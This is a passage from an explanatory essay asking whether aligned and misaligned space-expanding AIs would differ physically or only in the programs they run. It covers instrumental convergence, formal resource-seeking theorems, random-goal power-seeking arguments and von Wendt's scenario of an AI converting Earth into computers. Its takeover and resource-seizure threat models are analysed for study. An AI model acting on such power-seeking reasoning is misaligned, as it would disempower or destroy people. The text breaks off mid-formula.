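# Whether aligned and misaligned expanding AIs would differ physically or only in the computations they run

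## What is being compared when two futures are called physically alike?

Many writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would spread through space, gather matter and energy, and build computers with them. If they are right, a future shaped by an AI that shares human values might look, from outside, much like one shaped by an AI that does not, and differ mainly in which programs the computers run. Whether that is so depends partly on physics, partly on the AIs' goals, and a good deal on what "look alike" means.

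Suppose two AIs each control a star like the Sun. Each surrounds its star with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of structures that captures much of the star's light, and uses the power to run computers. One AI's computers simulate minds that live long and happy lives, while the other's calculate digits of pi for no further purpose. Most people would call the first future wonderful and the second a waste. If both AIs use the same chips, in the same numbers and on the same orbits, an astronomer many light-years away who measured the mass, temperature and total light of the two systems would find no difference. An engineer could find one by reading the chips' memory.

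Here we stipulate that the swarms match physically. Two such AIs might choose different chips, take different amounts of matter, or build something other than computers.

### What the AIs want

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with a final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of aeroplane passengers, nearly all of whom bought a ticket because they wanted to be somewhere else, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Passengers can share the instrumental goal of getting a ticket even if their final goals have nothing in common.

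More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If intelligence alone led every AI to the same values, there would not be two futures to compare. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how easy they are to build, though Bostrom thinks an AI that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

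An AI is aligned if its final goals, or the instructions it follows, lead to outcomes that people would endorse on reflection, and misaligned otherwise. This definition doesn't refer to matter or energy, so it doesn't determine how a future would look. Misaligned AIs could also produce very different futures. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom worried about an AI that fills space with paperclip factories, but also about a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. A swarm of computers running a false utopia could be much more similar to the swarm of happy minds than the pi swarm is, even in its software.

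Only some goals push an agent outwards. An expansive goal is a final goal that more matter, energy or space always serves better, with no nearby limit. Arbital gives a sufficient condition for the case of energy. Let π stand for a plan and E[U | π] for how well the agent expects that plan to serve its goal. Suppose that for every plan π₁ there is another plan π₂ that uses one more joule and has

E[U | π₂] > E[U | π₁].

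An agent that makes paperclips has a use for every joule it can get. So does an agent that builds a flourishing civilisation, since slightly more energy allows slightly more flourishing.

Modest-sounding goals can satisfy the condition too. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep spending resources to check that there were 32 and that all of them met the specification, as long as it had no better use for those resources. An agent that didn't satisfy the condition would need a task it could finish within a bounded region and with bounded effort, and a penalty on side effects. According to Arbital, such agents are possible, but designers would have to build them on purpose.

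### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

The standard examples of misaligned expansion are two imaginary machines, the paperclip maximiser and the squiggle maximiser. The paperclip maximiser tries to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first described it on a mailing list, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. In Bostrom's version, the AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", which are neither computers nor paperclips. The squiggles in the newer name are worthless molecular shapes. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had in mind an AI whose internal workings cause it to drift to an arbitrary goal, whereas many readers had pictured a factory owner's careless order. The new name also makes a small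 physical difference, because ordinary paperclips need steel, while molecular squiggles could be made of whatever atoms are plentiful.

The other machine has the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that an AI with this task might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Alignment Forum's *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says the idea may have originated with Minsky. In its version, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computronium (matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows) and exterminates humanity in the process.

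The example is now dated. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The communities around Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, certified it as correct the next day, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Finding the proof did not use up a planet. The example also had a problem from the start, because a proof ends the task. The goal is expansive only if the machine keeps checking its work, as the maker of 32 paperclips might. For most purposes, an AI that wants ever more digits of pi is a clearer example, because it never finishes.

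These machines differ physically because different kinds of things satisfy their goals. A computation goal is a final goal that an agent satisfies by running certain programs, and a product goal is one that it satisfies by making material objects or arrangements. Product goals need not be as arbitrary as making paperclips. The Alignment Forum entry on squiggles repeats Yudkowsky's example of an AI that takes smiles as its measure of human happiness and tiles the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

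Aligned and misaligned AIs could each have either computation goals or product goals. Running happy simulated minds and calculating digits of pi are both computation goals. Making paperclips is a product goal, and so is filling a galaxy with forests and people with living bodies, which many would endorse. An astronomer might well notice the physical differences between the forests and the pi machine, but might not notice any between the pi machine and the simulated minds. If some aligned and misaligned futures do look different, the reason may be that one AI had a product goal and the other had a computation goal, with alignment having little to do with it.

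### Levels of description

On nearly every account of computation, two futures that run different computations also differ physically, not only in their computations. A computer that simulates a mind and one that calculates pi, for example, hold different charges in their memory cells and switch different transistors at different moments. Philosophers disagree about which physical facts determine what program a machine is running. The open question is at what level of description the futures differ, that is, how finely one has to specify their physical states before the difference appears.

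Bostrom uses the example of two brains to show that fine-level differences can look small but profoundly affect function. If the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were side by side, an onlooker might be unable to tell whose was whose. The brains would look even more alike under a microscope, since both have the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron.

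For AIs that fill space with machinery, five levels cover most of what matters.

| Level | What a description at this level records | The two swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | The full physical state, down to every particle | Different |
| Machine states | The contents of every memory cell and the order in which they change | Different |
| Device design | The layout of processors, memory, connections and cooling | Same, by stipulation |
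| Bulk composition and energy flow | The amounts of each element, the total mass, the temperature and the light given off | Same |
| Effects on cosmic expansion | How far the AI's region reaches, how fast its edge moves, and whether turning matter into radiation on a vast scale alters the expansion of the universe | Same, if both AIs go on to other stars at the same rate |

Each row drops detail that the row above it contains, and the finer description always determines the coarser one. If L(s) is the description of a physical state s at level L, two futures s and t are alike at that level when L(s) = L(t). Futures that differ at one level therefore differ at every finer level too, so the most informative fact about a pair of futures is the coarsest level at which they differ. For the two swarms, that is the level of machine states.

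Exact equality is too strict a standard in practice, because two AIs with the same goal would not put every atom in the same place and might not choose the same orbits. A difference matters here only if it correlates with the goal, so that someone who knew L(s) and no finer detail could guess the goal better than chance. By that standard, a shifted orbit does not matter unless one of the programs needs it.

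The same standard explains why impressive engineering may reveal very little about its builders. The more goals a structure serves, the less anyone can learn from it about which goal its builders had. In an example on Arbital, a traveller lands on a distant planet and finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The traveller would rightly conclude that some intelligence built them, because a great many goals require moving matter and energy efficiently, but for the same reason could not tell whether the builders wanted to make cars or computers.

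A comparison must specify a time as well as a level. Arbital notes that the end states of making diamonds and making paperclips might have almost nothing in common, since a diamond might contain no iron, but the earlier work could be much the same. Two expanding AIs might be indistinguishable through millions of years of mining and travel, and differ only once they began making their end products.

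### Three claims that are easy to run together

A writer who says that aligned and misaligned futures would look alike may be making any of three claims, and the arguments for them are quite different.

The weakest claim of physical likeness, here called the same-matter claim, is that both AIs take the same matter and energy, from the same places and at about the same times. It doesn't cover what they do with it afterwards, so a galaxy of paperclips and a galaxy of cities count as alike. The claim rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. It fails wherever one of the AIs has a reason to leave something alone. Arbital gives the example of a person who treasures a particular oak tree and so will not cut it down for timber, even if doing so would serve many other goals. An aligned AI might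 likewise treasure many things that it could otherwise use as resources.

The same-structure claim adds that both AIs would turn the matter into the same kind of thing, usually said to be computers. Von Wendt, in the forum post *Prediction*, argues that any uncontrollable AI would turn the Earth into a giant computer. Even a squiggle maximiser would do better not to start making squiggles at once, because a better plan would be to convert nearly all the matter in the reachable universe, which requires far more advanced technology than transforming one planet.

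Instrumental convergence does not yield this conclusion by itself. Arbital describes a convergent strategy as a broad category that contains the best plans for most goals, though those plans may differ from one another. A narrower category is more likely to exclude some better plan, so "acquire resources" is a safe prediction, "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is not, and "build computers" falls somewhere between. Alignment Forum's *Computronium* attaches two conditions to building computers: more computing power must help the agent pursue its goal, and making computronium must not use up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal better in another form. The pi machine meets both conditions indefinitely. A paperclip maximiser meets them for a while, but atoms used in processors cannot also be used in paperclips, so at some point it would have to choose between the two.

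The strongest version, the program-only claim, adds that the devices also match, so the futures differ only in machine states and the particles that make up those states. The two swarms were designed to fit this claim. For it to hold in general, the best computer for running happy minds would also have to be the best for calculating pi. Present-day hardware gives no reason to assume this, since engineers design separate chips for graphics and for mining bitcoin. A simulated mind may need many parts in constant communication, which favours packing them close together, while a calculation that splits into independent pieces can run on machines that hardly ever exchange a message. A defender of the claim would have to show either that physical limits force all good computers into one design or that some general-purpose design runs every program about equally well. Neither follows from an AI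 wanting resources, or even wanting computers.

The program-only claim entails the same-structure claim, which entails the same-matter claim. If an aligned AI would keep half of its galaxy as wilderness and a misaligned one would use all of it, all three claims are false. If one would fill its galaxy with paperclips and the other with computers, the first two claims are false, but the same-matter claim could still be true.

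## Why would agents with different goals take the same matter and energy?

Any project in the physical world needs some matter and energy, whatever its purpose. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies, which he called "drives", unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Among the tendencies he listed were acquiring resources and using them efficiently. An AI that makes paperclips could seek out asteroids just because it knows they contain metal, without having any urge to own them.

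Bostrom applied the argument to space. He reasoned that an AI with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, backup systems and defences, so almost any goal would give it a use for more of both. Acquiring them would also take far less effort once the AI could build von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that make copies of themselves. The AI would need to build only one successful probe, because the probe's copies would carry out the rest of the expansion. Another star system would then be worth taking even if it helped only slightly with the AI's goal.

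Bostrom argued that even an AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet would harvest distant stars, because it could use them to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to strengthen the planet's defences. Each addition would help less than the one before, but if getting more resources also kept becoming easier, the AI might never have a reason to stop, and could end up taking the same matter as a paperclip maximiser.

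Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop it either. Suppose an agent discounts the future at a rate r, so that a benefit B at time t is worth only Be^(−rt) to it now. The speed of light limits how fast its territory can grow, and in the long run the discount shrinks the value of new territory faster than the territory expands. Bostrom pointed out that the discount shrinks the cost of each future probe too. If a probe costs C and pays back B after a delay L, the agent wants to launch it when

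Be^(−rL) > C,

and the launch date doesn't appear in this condition. The delay does appear, though, and between stars it would be long. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a payoff 1,000 years away counts for about 1/22,000 of its face value, so a fairly impatient agent might never launch a probe at all.

### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. Their universe has n regions, each in some state. At each time step the agent picks an action in each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions at each step, and the resources a region gets determine which actions the agent can take there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and whatever remains goes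 back into the pool.

Resources in this sense can include technologies that certain actions require, as well as matter and energy. The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent no effective actions in a distant region until it has used the resources needed to get there.

The agent judges the universe by its final state, and its utility is a sum over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

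The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total utility. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region. Nothing that happens there matters to the agent for its own sake, but the region may still contribute resources to the pool.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that gives back all the resources it borrows and, at least once, produces extra ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later collect more than was used to make them. A "free lunch" borrows nothing. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan leaves idle.

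By Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to region i and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its optimal strategies, then at least one optimal strategy extracts new resources from region i. The proof adds the cheap lunch to the original strategy. The result is still optimal because every borrowed resource is returned to the other regions, and the agent doesn't mind what happens in region i. But the original strategy is also still optimal and may leave region i alone, so the theorem shows only that the agent may extract resources there.

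Theorem 2 is about what the agent must do, and it requires the extra resources to be useful. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without additional resources. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs for some plan b in the other regions, with

U(b) > u.

Then every optimal strategy extracts new resources from region i. Any strategy that does not extract them achieves at most u plus the constant value of region i, while the agent could achieve U(b) plus the same constant.

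Theorem 3 covers agents that do care about region i. Let Δuᵢ be the difference in value between the best and worst states of the region. If

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ,

every optimal strategy still extracts resources from region i, because even the worst damage there would cost the agent less than it gains elsewhere.

None of the three theorems concerns how much the agent takes. A single productive action is enough, so an agent that put up a few solar panels and one that dismantled the planet would both count.

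Whether exploiting a real place yields more resources than it uses depends on physics and technology. The physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take nearby resources as well as richer ones elsewhere. To show that it would spare the Earth, one would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries on the order of 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Exploiting some places, such as the thin gas between galaxies, might well use more than it yields, but then AIs with quite different goals would have the same reason to skip them.

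Others have argued that powerful AIs would trade with people instead of robbing them, since trade is also useful for many goals. In the model, an agent that is indifferent to a region's inhabitants trades with them only while trade yields more than taking what they have.

### Eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. In each region and at each step, the agent can burn one bit, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The agent gives each region a weight of zero or more, and its utility is the weighted number of 1s at the end.

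If the agent gives a region zero weight and the other regions start with at least m 0s in total, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the zero-weight region, or all but one. If the agent left two bits there unburnt while a 0 remained in a region it cared about, it could have burnt one of the two bits and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no such 0 remained, it must have burnt bits in regions it cared about, and it would have done better to burn bits in the zero-weight region instead.

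The following example uses these rules but is not from the paper. Two regions have four bits each, all starting at 0, and the agent starts with no energy. An agent that values only region 1 burns a bit in region 2 at the first step. At each later step, it spends one unit of energy to set a bit in region 1 to 1 and burns another bit in region 2 if any are left. After five steps, region 1 is 1111 and region 2 is XXXX. An agent that values only region 2 does the reverse.

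| What the agent values | Region 1 at the end | Region 2 at the end | 1s | Burnt | Still 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s in region 1 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1s in region 2 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1s in region 1, and region 2 as it found it | XX11 | 0000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first two agents end with the same totals, and only the locations differ. The totals match because each 1 requires the energy from one burnt bit, so eight 0s can become at most four 1s, and any agent that gives at least one region a positive weight reaches that limit. An agent that values 1s equally wherever they are also ends with four 1s and four Xs, and doesn't care which bits are which. An observer who could only count bits couldn't tell these agents apart. An observer who could see where the burnt region was would have a clue, but only about agents whose goals favour one place over another.

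Whether an agent takes resources can also depend on the starting state. If region 1 had begun as 1111, the agent that values only region 1 would already have had everything it wanted. It would have lost nothing by burning region 2, as in Theorem 1, but it would have had no reason to. The agent that values only region 2 would still have burned all of region 1.

In the Bit Universe, caring about a region does not protect it. An agent that gives a region positive weight leaves at most one 0 there and either burns the other bits or sets them to 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take this as a warning about AIs that care about the place where humans live but want it arranged differently.

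An agent leaves a region alone only if it values the region as it is. Region weights can't express this, but the general function Uᵢ can. The agent in the last row of the table gets one point for every 1 in region 1, and three points if region 2 still reads 0000 at the end. Without touching region 2, it can burn two bits of region 1 and flip the other two, which gives it 2 + 3 = 5 points. If it burns region 2, it gets 4. It therefore leaves region 2 alone, and the difference shows up even in the totals. In the terms of Theorem 3, u is 2, U(b) is 4 and Δu₂ is 3, so the condition for taking the region fails. If the untouched region were worth only one point, the agent would burn it.

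### Agents that care what happens to a region

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that results like these support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising, since agents readily use up things whose welfare matters little to them, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. The fear is supposed to extend to AIs that care about people, but the weight on humanity's region is an input to the Bit Universe, and Thorstad sees no reason to expect designers to make it small. If they made it large, resources would flow into that region instead of out of it.

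This is a fair reply to a prediction of catastrophe, but it does not damage the same-matter claim. Let people live in region 2 of the eight-bit universe and want it to read 1111. If the designers put all the weight on region 2, the AI burns region 1 for their benefit. If the designers put all the weight on region 1, the AI burns region 2 and the people with it. It uses all eight bits in both cases. (Thorstad's restatement of the rules lets agents burn only 1s. A universe of 0s would then contain no fuel, which is why the example follows the original rules.)

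Some of Thorstad's other suggestions would change what the AI takes. Designers might give it a side-constraint, a rule against certain acts however good their consequences. An AI that refuses to dismantle inhabited planets doesn't fit the model, in which only final states count. It could leave a planet alone even if dismantling it would lead to a better outcome by the AI's own goals.

Thorstad also mentions bounded utility functions, which cannot rise above some ceiling. A ceiling alone may not change much, since an agent that gets ever closer to it without reaching it still gains a little from each extra joule. But diminishing returns matter in combination with Theorem 3. The agent weighs its attachment to region i against U(b) − u, the value that the region's resources would add to everything else it has. If it already has a billion other regions and each extra one helps less, that value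 may be tiny, and a slight attachment to the region as it stands could be enough for the agent to leave it intact.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. How much similar restraint in an AI would change the physical future depends on how much the AI spares. An AI that spared the Earth out of mild affection and took the rest of the galaxy would take only one planet less than an AI that took everything.

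### Random goals

The model doesn't establish a conclusion about nearly all goals, which is what Omohundro and Bostrom wanted. It covers only agents that add up the value of regions and would be better off with more resources. It also has no uncertainty, and since only the final state counts, the agent has no preference for getting things sooner.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what follows without such assumptions. He distinguishes the value of having something from the rationality of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way.

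Gallow then imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with random desires. Her desires assign each complete way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her. These numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as the same amount below it. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, she is as likely to prefer mining the asteroid belt as leaving it alone.

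When Sia has three or more options, or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds that she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her own desires, or give her more choices later. The lean towards certainty arises because a gamble's expected utility is an average over many possible outcomes and so tends to be middling, while a sure thing's can be very high or very low and so has a better chance of being the highest. Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources as such.

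Few of the goals in this debate are random in the way Sia's desires are. The numbers for how much she desires different worlds are independent, so a Sia who loves the world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other Sia to love the world with a million and one. Very few agents of this kind would have expansive goals, so Gallow's result is compatible with Theorem 2. The result does count against predicting expansion from intelligence alone.

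Even if an agent's desires are random, a bias towards having more choices could lead it to take resources. Suppose an agent called Sia can stay at home, which leads to one fixed outcome, or gather resources that let her choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite and gathering has no drawbacks, there is a 90% chance that she gathers. Gallow accepts that getting more choices may sometimes involve acquiring resources, but denies that the two are the same.

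Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position allows everything that another allows and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. General-purpose resources such as energy might provide this kind of power, though Tarsney warns that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

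An agent that takes matter can no longer leave it as it was. In the eight-bit universe, burning region 2 lets the agent reach 1111 in region 1, but it can then never end with 0000 in region 2. Neither position allows everything that the other does, so we can't use this simple notion of power to predict which one an unknown agent would choose. The lost option matters most to agents such as the one that values region 2 as it found it.

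Tarsney proves that a better definition of power cannot remove all such gaps. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless does better in the first position, where it can guarantee a perfect outcome instead of having a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, we can't say which position it is more likely to choose.

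The prediction is stronger for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would want such power unless pursuing it had serious downsides or they already expected something very good without it. Tarsney thinks convergence may have relatively little predictive value in a crowded world with many strong competitors. An AI spreading through empty space would be much closer to the case where convergence is informative.

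But an AI could want to control a region without using it up. An AI that wanted to keep region 2 at 0000 would have a reason to control it, if only to stop another AI from burning it. Tarsney's argument therefore better supports the prediction that AIs with different goals would all try to control the same regions than the prediction that they would all use them up.

### Agents with many values

These models also assume that an agent ranks all outcomes on a single scale. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen argues that intelligence in the real world can't work like this. Living things have no overall utility function. They have many partly independent ways of evaluating things, such as disliking bitter tastes or fearing the sound of a cracking twig. These also direct an animal's attention, and Heylighen argues that without such guidance an agent would face more possibilities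 than it could search. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every potential obstacle, such as termites and sunspots, would first have to list them all and would never finish.

Heylighen thinks that large language models avoid this problem because they absorb human values along with knowledge from the human text they learn from. If someone asked one to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, turning people into paperclips would not come up as a plausible step. He concludes that the convergence argument does not apply to them.

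The impossibility of searching every plan rules out perfect optimisers, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already conceded that literal maximisation is intractable and that their model can't show when a limited agent would start seizing resources. They argue only that a powerful system that approximates maximisation would probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, since chess programs beat the best human players without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences. An agent can realise that more energy would help without listing every obstacle. If anything, "get more energy" is a convenient rule of thumb for an agent that can't search through every plan.

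Heylighen's argument that competing values tend to hold one another's extremes in check is harder to dismiss. An agent with many values can still seek resources, as humans do, and several of its values may each have a use for the same star. But the more things an agent values, the more likely it is that getting materials would mean destroying one of them. An AI with many values might use Jupiter for fuel but leave Saturn intact because it values the rings.

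### Where the same-matter claim holds

The case that two AIs with different goals would take the same matter and energy is strongest when both goals are expansive, neither AI values any place as it is, and neither follows rules that put places off limits. Both must also be patient, competent planners, with no rivals strong enough to make expansion use up a lot of resources. Each AI then has a reason to take something from every region that yields more resources than it takes to exploit. A machine that calculates digits of pi would meet these conditions, as would a paperclip maximiser or an AI whose only aim was to create as many happy lives as possible.

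Even then, the theorems guarantee only that no worthwhile region goes untouched. The claim that both AIs take the same matter also requires them to take similar amounts at similar times, which needs further assumptions. If every piece of usable matter always has a better use elsewhere, as in the eight-bit universe, both AIs will eventually take all of it, but the order can differ. An AI that cares most about its home system might fetch fuel from other stars as soon as it can, while one with no preferred location would start with whatever was easiest to get.

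The claim fails for an AI that has a small task, such as delivering milk, and no reason to keep improving on it. It also fails for one that wants to leave enough of the universe as it found it. Such AIs could be aligned or misaligned. A misaligned AI might value the craters of Mercury for reasons nobody shares, and an aligned one might be a modest assistant that never leaves the Earth. Instrumental convergence can't settle whether people would, on reflection, want an aligned AI to set aside large parts of space, because that depends on human values.

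## Would the matter end up as computers, or is computing only a stage?

Two AIs that have taken the same matter still have to decide what to make of it. In *Prediction*, Karl von Wendt argues that both would build computers, as the same-structure claim says. His argument starts from the squiggle maximiser.

Once free of human control, this AI would have to divide its resources between making squiggles and improving its own intelligence. Squiggles made early would add almost nothing to the eventual total, whereas intelligence gained early would improve every later plan. Greater intelligence might lead to better factories, or even to ways to travel faster than light or create new universes full of squiggles. So the AI should improve its intelligence first, which takes computing power, and the nearest material for computers is the Earth. The same reasoning works for any goal without a deadline.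 Nearly all living things would die, if only because the computers left no room for them or gave off too much heat.

Von Wendt thinks the AI would never know enough to stop, because it could never be certain it had no rivals. Another superintelligence might exist somewhere in space, and the more intelligent of the two would probably win. The AI should therefore keep improving its intelligence until further improvement would reduce the number of squiggles it could make in the time left. Reaching that point might take millions or even billions of years.

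In the comments on *A Friendly Face*, a 2023 story about an AI takeover, von Wendt extended the prediction to most of the rest of the universe, partly because of the threat from expanding alien civilisations. He said the story only hints at this idea because its authors had not discussed it thoroughly. *Paths to failure*, a forum post by O'Connell, Ishan, von Wendt and colleagues, describes the giant computer as speculation.

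### Heat, distance and impatience

One reader of *Prediction* objected that a solid planet would make a bad computer because it would be hard to cool. A sphere has less surface for its volume than any other shape, and doubling its width halves the surface available to cool each cubic metre. Even if only the crust were computers, the rock beneath would hinder cooling. The reader would instead build the computers from asteroids and put them in orbit around the Sun.

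Von Wendt replied that he had meant only the Earth's surface, that the AI might use the planet's internal heat instead of sunlight, and that a Dyson sphere might be better in the long run. Internal heat would not help much, because it reaches the surface at about 0.09 watts per square metre, thousands of times less than sunlight, and a computer running on it still has to get rid of its waste heat. But this objection only changes where the computers go, which matters more for the Earth's inhabitants than for the same-structure claim. A critic in the comments on *A Friendly Face* pointed out that the Earth has a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources and that a cold place like Pluto would suit computers better, so an AI would lose little by sparing the Earth.

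The same critic doubted that a planet-sized computer could work as a single mind, because signals would take too long to cross it. The critic said light takes an eighth of a second to cross the Earth, but that is roughly the time it takes to circle it. Going straight through takes about 0.04 seconds, which is still long enough for a processor running at 3 billion cycles a second to complete more than 100 million cycles. The critic expected a hierarchy of many separate minds. That would still be a mass of computers, though the AI might gain less from adding another mind to the group than from enlarging a single one.

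Another reader asked why the AI should be so patient. Von Wendt conceded that his argument may fail for some agents that discount the future, but replied that a universe of squiggles is so much better than an Earth of squiggles that even a high discount rate would justify some delay. An agent with a discount rate of r a year will wait at most ln(F)/r years for F times as much of what it wants. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. By the economist Robin Hanson's round figures, quoted in *The future of growth*, the solar system has 10⁵⁷ and the galaxy 10⁷⁰. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the agent would wait up to about 1,600 years to have the solar system instead of the Earth, and up to about 4,600 years to have the galaxy. The first wait might well be long enough, but the second is too short, because reaching the far side of the galaxy takes tens of thousands of years even at the speed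 of light.

A large computer might also turn against its owner. One commenter suggested that the more computronium there is, the greater the chance that some part of it will malfunction and revolt. Bostrom likewise notes that a dominant AI unsure of its stability might avoid developing technologies that would make a rebellion easier. Von Wendt's remedy was to double-check everything and build spare capacity, which would require even more computers. This works well against random faults. If three computers vote on each answer and each is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. It doesn't work if the computers share a flaw or conspire. An AI that wanted squiggles and feared a revolt could instead build factories too simple to conspire.

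### Computers as a means and as an end

The most important objection to the same-structure claim is that intelligence may be useful only up to a point. One commenter argued that no AI could beat a human chess master if it started with a big enough handicap, such as a missing rook, and concluded that the Earth would become a giant factory rather than a giant computer. A missing rook may be too small a handicap, but an AI with only a king could not win however well it played.

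Von Wendt answered that more computing power always improves performance at some tasks, such as calculating digits of pi or predicting the future. The commenter replied that an AI would care only about the tasks its goal required, and that an AI that just wanted to exist as long as possible might soon learn nearly everything relevant to that. Von Wendt then brought up the possible rival again.

Pi is a poor example for von Wendt's purpose. It shows that some AIs would always want more computers, but the pi machine wants them because calculating is its final goal, not because it needs to think harder about how to achieve something else. Computers are the end state for any AI with a computation goal. The pi machine might spend its first century looking for faster algorithms, but when it ran out of ideas, it would use the same computers to calculate pi. An AI whose goal was to run happy simulated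 minds would also keep its computers, and so would one that valued intelligence for its own sake. According to Alignment Forum, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis values intelligence in this way, and Yudkowsky did before 2001.

An AI with a product goal makes computers as a means to that goal, so it has a reason to stop making them once they no longer help enough. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He also notes that, in standard models of decision-making, information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. A paperclip maximiser that has already found the best way to make paperclips therefore gains nothing by thinking about it further.

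A goal may also move from one category to the other. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) describes tremendous economic pressure to replace physical things with virtual ones, a trend Omohundro said he did not cherish. An AI that wanted people to enjoy mountain views could use much less matter by simulating the mountains. This pressure does not affect an AI that values only physical paperclips.

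### When research runs out

An AI reaches technological maturity when it can do nearly everything useful to it that physics allows, so further research yields little. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a related idea, the technological completion conjecture: if research never effectively stops, civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom notes that this could be false if a technology is possible but too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or if it is within reach but nobody ever develops it. In the first case, research could still become almost useless, since an AI that can't reach the last few inventions has little reason to build more computers to look for them.

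Hanson claims in *Limits to Art* that economic growth from innovation will essentially have ended within a million years. He argues from arithmetic in *The future of growth*. The world economy has been doubling about every 15 years, and 10,000 years at that rate would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰, vastly more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. In a passage that Business Insider quotes in *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson allows that we might greatly misunderstand the laws of physics.

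A critic whom Hanson quotes objects that even if science were complete, people might go on inventing new applications for ever, just as they might go on making new art. This could be true of a civilisation that values novelty. But new art would be part of what that civilisation wants to produce, so it isn't a reason for a paperclip maximiser to keep doing research.

Growth can also slow to almost nothing without reaching a ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses a model by the economist Charles Jones in which technology A improves at the rate

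dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

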